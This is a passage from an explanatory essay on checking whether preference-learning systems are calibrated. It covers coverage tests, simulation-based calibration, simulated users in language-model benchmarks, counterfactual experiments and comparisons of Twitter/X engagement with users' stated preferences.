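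With only 200 diners, the measured coverage will vary by chance. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so a calibrated learner should usually score between 86% and 94%. A learner with a true coverage of 80% would score below 86% about 98% of the time. Detecting smaller shortfalls requires more simulated people, and 900 would reduce the standard error at 90% coverage to one point.

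The researcher should also repeat the test with different amounts of data, because a learner that looks tolerable in a short trial can be badly overconfident after a year of use. With 100 ratings per diner instead of 25, the first learner's coverage for polite diners falls from 56% to 9%, while the third learner's rises to about 99%.

The last step is to let the assistant act and measure its regret. Suppose it books the restaurant whenever it estimates the value to be above 0. Perfect decisions would earn 0.5 per diner on average. The assistant falls short of this by 0.005 with honest diners, 0.016 with polite ones and 0.020 with erratic ones. These losses are the same for all three learners because each uses the average rating as its best estimate. The third learner's wider intervals would make a difference only if the assistant used them, for example to decide when to ask.

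Regret also depends on the decisions the researcher chooses for the test. Politeness causes little regret here because it changes the decision only when the restaurant and eating at home are nearly equal in value. If the assistant were buying a pass for 100 meals, each wrong decision would cause 100 times as much regret. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward instead of the regret because a small error in the reward can lead to a large loss in some environments. Researchers can't test every environment, but they can fix a varied set in advance and include some in which the best options are close in value.

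### Why passing a calibration check can mean little

Low coverage can also come from faulty software, so the researcher needs to check that the software computes its posterior correctly. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely applicable method. The researcher draws a true value from the learner's own prior and uses the learner's human model to generate data from that value. The software then draws, say, 99 samples from its posterior, and the researcher counts how many fall below the true value.

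If the software is correct, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The researcher repeats this many times and plots the counts. If they pile up at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, the posteriors are too wide. Mostly high counts mean the estimates are too low.

One simulated person is not enough to test calibration. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that a correct 95% interval still misses 5% of the time, and that Bayesian intervals are generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each true value. For example, none of the third learner's coverage figures in the table is 90%, because each column contains only one kind of diner. Its coverage would be exactly 90% if the error in people's ratings varied from diner to diner as the learner assumes.

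As in the grid-world tests, the simulated people behave exactly as the learner expects. Even the learner that assumed people usually pick the option they like less would pass, because its simulated people would usually pick that option. Talts and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks the computation and can't show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

They recommend testing the model's assumptions separately, by comparing its predictions with real data. But the first learner would pass that test too if its diners politely rated every meal 0.3 too high. Its estimates of their values would be 0.3 too high, but it would predict future ratings correctly because those would be inflated by the same amount. A learner can therefore pass both checks and still have 56% coverage.

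*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to check whether the computation works for the particular data a researcher has observed. This is useful when software fails only on some kinds of data. But it doesn't help with a wrong model of people, because the check still assumes the model is correct.

### Preferences planted for language models to find

Researchers have also used simulated users to test how language models infer preferences. An early study, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu et al., 2024), found that Google's Gemma 2 models did not get better at recommending flights as they saw more of a user's choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* adds that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

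*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of training on a flight recommendation task. Each simulated user has a hidden weight for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. A separate Bayesian program receives the same choices, keeps a probability distribution over the weights and makes its own recommendations.

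*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three versions of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The original version agreed with a Bayesian program's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The model seems to have learned something about handling uncertainty from the program's recommendations that it did not learn from users' true choices. Both trained versions disagreed with the program more often when the program was unsure.

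The models were also more decisive than the program, putting more probability on the flight they chose. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because an assistant that thinks a flight has a 60% chance of being the user's favourite may still do best to recommend it every time. To get closer to the beliefs behind the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover the program's probabilities from the models' internal activity. The readouts worked better for the version trained on the program's recommendations.

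All of these comparisons are with the Bayesian program rather than the weights that the researchers planted, so a model could match the program exactly and still inherit any mistake in the program's model of people. The researchers made some users choose at random in up to three rounds, but again scored the models by their agreement with the program. A test of coverage would take a set of weights that a model's decoded beliefs give 90% probability and count how often it contained the planted weights, including for users with biases that the program doesn't allow for.

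Other benchmarks hide preferences in conversations. *UserBench* (2025) simulates travellers who reveal a preference only when the assistant asks about it or makes no progress for several turns, and even then only indirectly. The simulated user in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) never states a preference, but reacts when the assistant does something relevant to one. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover hidden preferences, though their success varies widely between tasks.

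An assistant can uncover a preference and still be too sure of it, or not sure enough. To test for this, a researcher could adapt any of these benchmarks by stopping the conversation partway, asking the assistant how probable each possible preference is, and comparing its answers with the hidden settings. The simulated shoppers in *Beyond expert users* (2026) form their preferences during the conversation, so the researcher would also have to decide in advance whether to use what a shopper wanted at the start or by the end, because an interval the assistant gives might contain the first but not the second.

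### Whether simulated people are realistic enough

A serious objection to these experiments is that simulated people behave as their designers think people behave. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), for example, reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant's question matches it. An assistant tested only on such users could safely treat silence about an allergy as no evidence either way. Real people often mention allergies unprompted, so their silence is evidence that they don't have one.

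When a language model plays the user, the planted preference may not control what the user does. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that prompt-based simulators struggle to keep to their assigned goals or profiles. If a learner's coverage is low, the researcher can't tell whether the learner misread the user or the user didn't act on the planted preference. The flight task avoids this problem by calculating each choice from the hidden weights.

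*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. The researchers recruited 451 participants for 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. They gave the participants the scripted goals a simulator would normally get and had them deal with the same AI agent as the simulators. They then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled the participants. The score covers how users communicate, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors, as well as how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it.

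Separate groups of participants scored 92.7 for similarity to each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes a growing body of work in which role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative to stand in for people.

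These findings are a reason to doubt good results more than bad ones. If a learner's coverage drops sharply when simulated diners are slightly polite, its designer has found a real weakness, provided that some real diners are polite. If coverage stays the same, the designer knows only that the learner can handle the biases that were simulated. One precaution is to have a separate team choose the biases, preferably from experiments on real people, and keep them secret until the learner is finished.

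Researchers can also assign goals to real people, as Zhou and colleagues did with their scripts. The participants' hesitations and misunderstandings are real even though their goals are assigned. But someone told to want a cheap flight may pursue it less stubbornly than someone short of money, so researchers have to assume that people act on an assigned goal much as they would on their own.

### Changing the setting

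When nobody has planted the preferences, a researcher can still test what a learner's conclusion implies about situations the learner hasn't seen. Steinhardt proposes counting an inferred value as good if it leads to accurate predictions across many counterfactual situations, ones that could occur but haven't. The inferred utility would then have to be right in every aspect that affects what a person does in those situations, though it could still differ from the real one in other aspects. Steinhardt accepts that it is unclear how to train a learner this way, because the data seldom include the counterfactual situations.

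An experimenter can best test confidence about hidden preferences by creating a setting in which rival explanations of past behaviour predict different actions. For instance, a shopkeeper who offered a discount in July could offer the next one in January to find out whether customers love discounts or just want cold drinks in summer. Chan and colleagues describe a simulated person who heads for the nearer of two rewards. A learner that assumes noisy but far-sighted choices infers that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the other, or more. But a person who plans only four steps ahead would do the same however valuable the distant reward was. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could start the person within four steps of both rewards.

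The same approach can help with the person who picks A 60% of the time. Suppose A and B are drinks, and A has always stood on the left. The person may prefer A. Or they may value B 0.1 more but have a habit of reaching to the left, or a habit of picking A's familiar label. If the habit adds a constant pull to a Boltzmann choice with a β of 1, the three explanations predict these chances of picking A:

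| Setting | Prefers A | Prefers B, reaches left | Prefers B, drawn to A's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on the left, usual labels | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A on the right, usual labels | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| A on the right, plain labels | 60% | 35% | 48% |

In the first setting, no number of choices can change the odds between these explanations. With A on the right, about 36 choices are enough on average to produce odds of 100 to 1 between a preference for A and a habit of reaching left. Detecting the other habit requires plain labels and takes about 150 choices, because 60% and 48% are closer together. The researcher should record each explanation's predictions before collecting the data, because it is otherwise easy to adjust a favourite explanation until it fits.

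This test assumes that the person's preference stays the same when the setting changes. If they pick A less often with plain labels, the original label may have triggered a habit, or they may have liked the label itself and now have less reason to choose the drink. The researcher could try to distinguish these explanations with another setting, but each new test needs its own assumption about what has stayed the same.

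Some explanations will fit the results of every test. If the person prefers B but feels drawn to A in whatever form it appears, they will act like someone who prefers A in all three settings. So will someone who prefers B and reliably chooses what they want least. Other tests are possible in principle but not in practice. A researcher can't give Bob a smoking treatment that doesn't exist, or let someone affect the strangers whose happiness they may care about. A learner's confidence on these points has to come from assumptions about people, and more experiments of this kind won't show whether that confidence is justified.

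### Comparing choices with what people say

People also reveal something about their preferences when they explain a choice, answer a survey or look back on a decision. These signals can expose mistakes that further choices never would.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), compared what Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted. During the experiment, in February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting actions such as replying, reposting or lingering. For 806 users, the researchers collected the top ten posts that this algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

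Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But in a survey, users rated its posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest posts, and its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. A learner that treated engagement as evidence of preference would have become very confident that the ranked feed was better, because Twitter could supply almost unlimited engagement data. If the survey answers are closer than engagement to what people want, the learner would have been wrong about political posts.

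The survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what users want. Participants judged about twenty posts in a row, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out fatigue. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. When the researchers built a feed from the posts each user said they wanted, it contained less anger but also fewer posts from the user's political opponents, which some users might consider a flaw if they thought about it.

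Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar conflict after Twitter became X. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or concern for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm amplified.

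Among the same people, some kinds of behaviour also matched stated values more closely than others. The correlation between users' stated values and the posts they engaged with was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies among Democrats, and 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06 among Republicans. People often seem to reply to posts because they object to them, yet Epstein and colleagues cite evidence that X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A learner that uses the same human model to interpret replies and likes will misread one of them. The figures for replies are rough because the researchers had only 961 labelled actions in total, and replies made up just 6.8% of engagement.

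### When agreement between signals is worth something

If choices and survey answers both suggest that someone prefers A, it is tempting to treat this as strong confirmation. How strong it is depends on why each signal might be wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, A and B are equally likely beforehand, and both signals are wrong together with probability q. When they agree, the odds that they are right are

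(0.6 + q) / q

If the two signals' errors are independent, q is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the odds are 16 to 1. If the signals always fail together, q is 0.2 and the odds are 4 to 1, so the second signal adds no information.

A high rate of agreement between two signals doesn't show whether their errors are independent. Two signals that agree for 95% of people could be independent and each about 97% accurate, or they could each be 80% accurate and share most of their errors. Researchers therefore need to know where the errors come from. When a person gives up on restaurant B after one bad meal, their choices and survey answers both reflect the same false belief. Bob's denial about the risks of smoking could also affect both what he does and what he says.

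Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when the sources have different weaknesses. Milli and colleagues asked users what emotions each post's author was expressing, then asked the language model GPT-4 the same question. Users might have misread authors because of their own politics, while GPT-4 couldn't see images or linked pages. These weaknesses are largely different, so it is reassuring that the two sets of labels led to similar conclusions. The agreement supports the findings about the posts' content, but it doesn't show that users' answers about what they wanted to see were right.

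Even a good second signal can mislead in a test of coverage. Suppose a learner's intervals are perfectly calibrated, and the researcher checks them against survey answers that are unbiased but as uncertain as the learner's own estimates. If the two sets of errors are independent, the 90% intervals will contain the survey answer only 76% of the time. A researcher who treated the survey as the truth would wrongly conclude that the learner was overconfident. If the learner and the survey share errors, their estimates will be closer together, which can make an overconfident learner look calibrated.

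To get a signal with different errors, the researcher can give people information they lacked when they chose. The diner who gave up on restaurant B could have several free meals there and then say which restaurant they prefer. This removes the false belief that affected both earlier signals. It assumes that the meals teach the diner about B without changing their tastes, which is plausible for a few dinners but less so for a year in a new career.

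Asking people later whether they regret a choice can also help, because by then they know more about how it turned out. But they may blame a good decision for a bad result. The passenger whose bus is late one day in ten may regret taking it on that day, even if it was the best choice given what they knew. People may also defend a poor choice because they made it. The researcher could ask some people before they learn the outcome and others afterwards. If their answers differ, the judgment depends partly on luck, and they shouldn't treat it as a direct measure of what people wanted.
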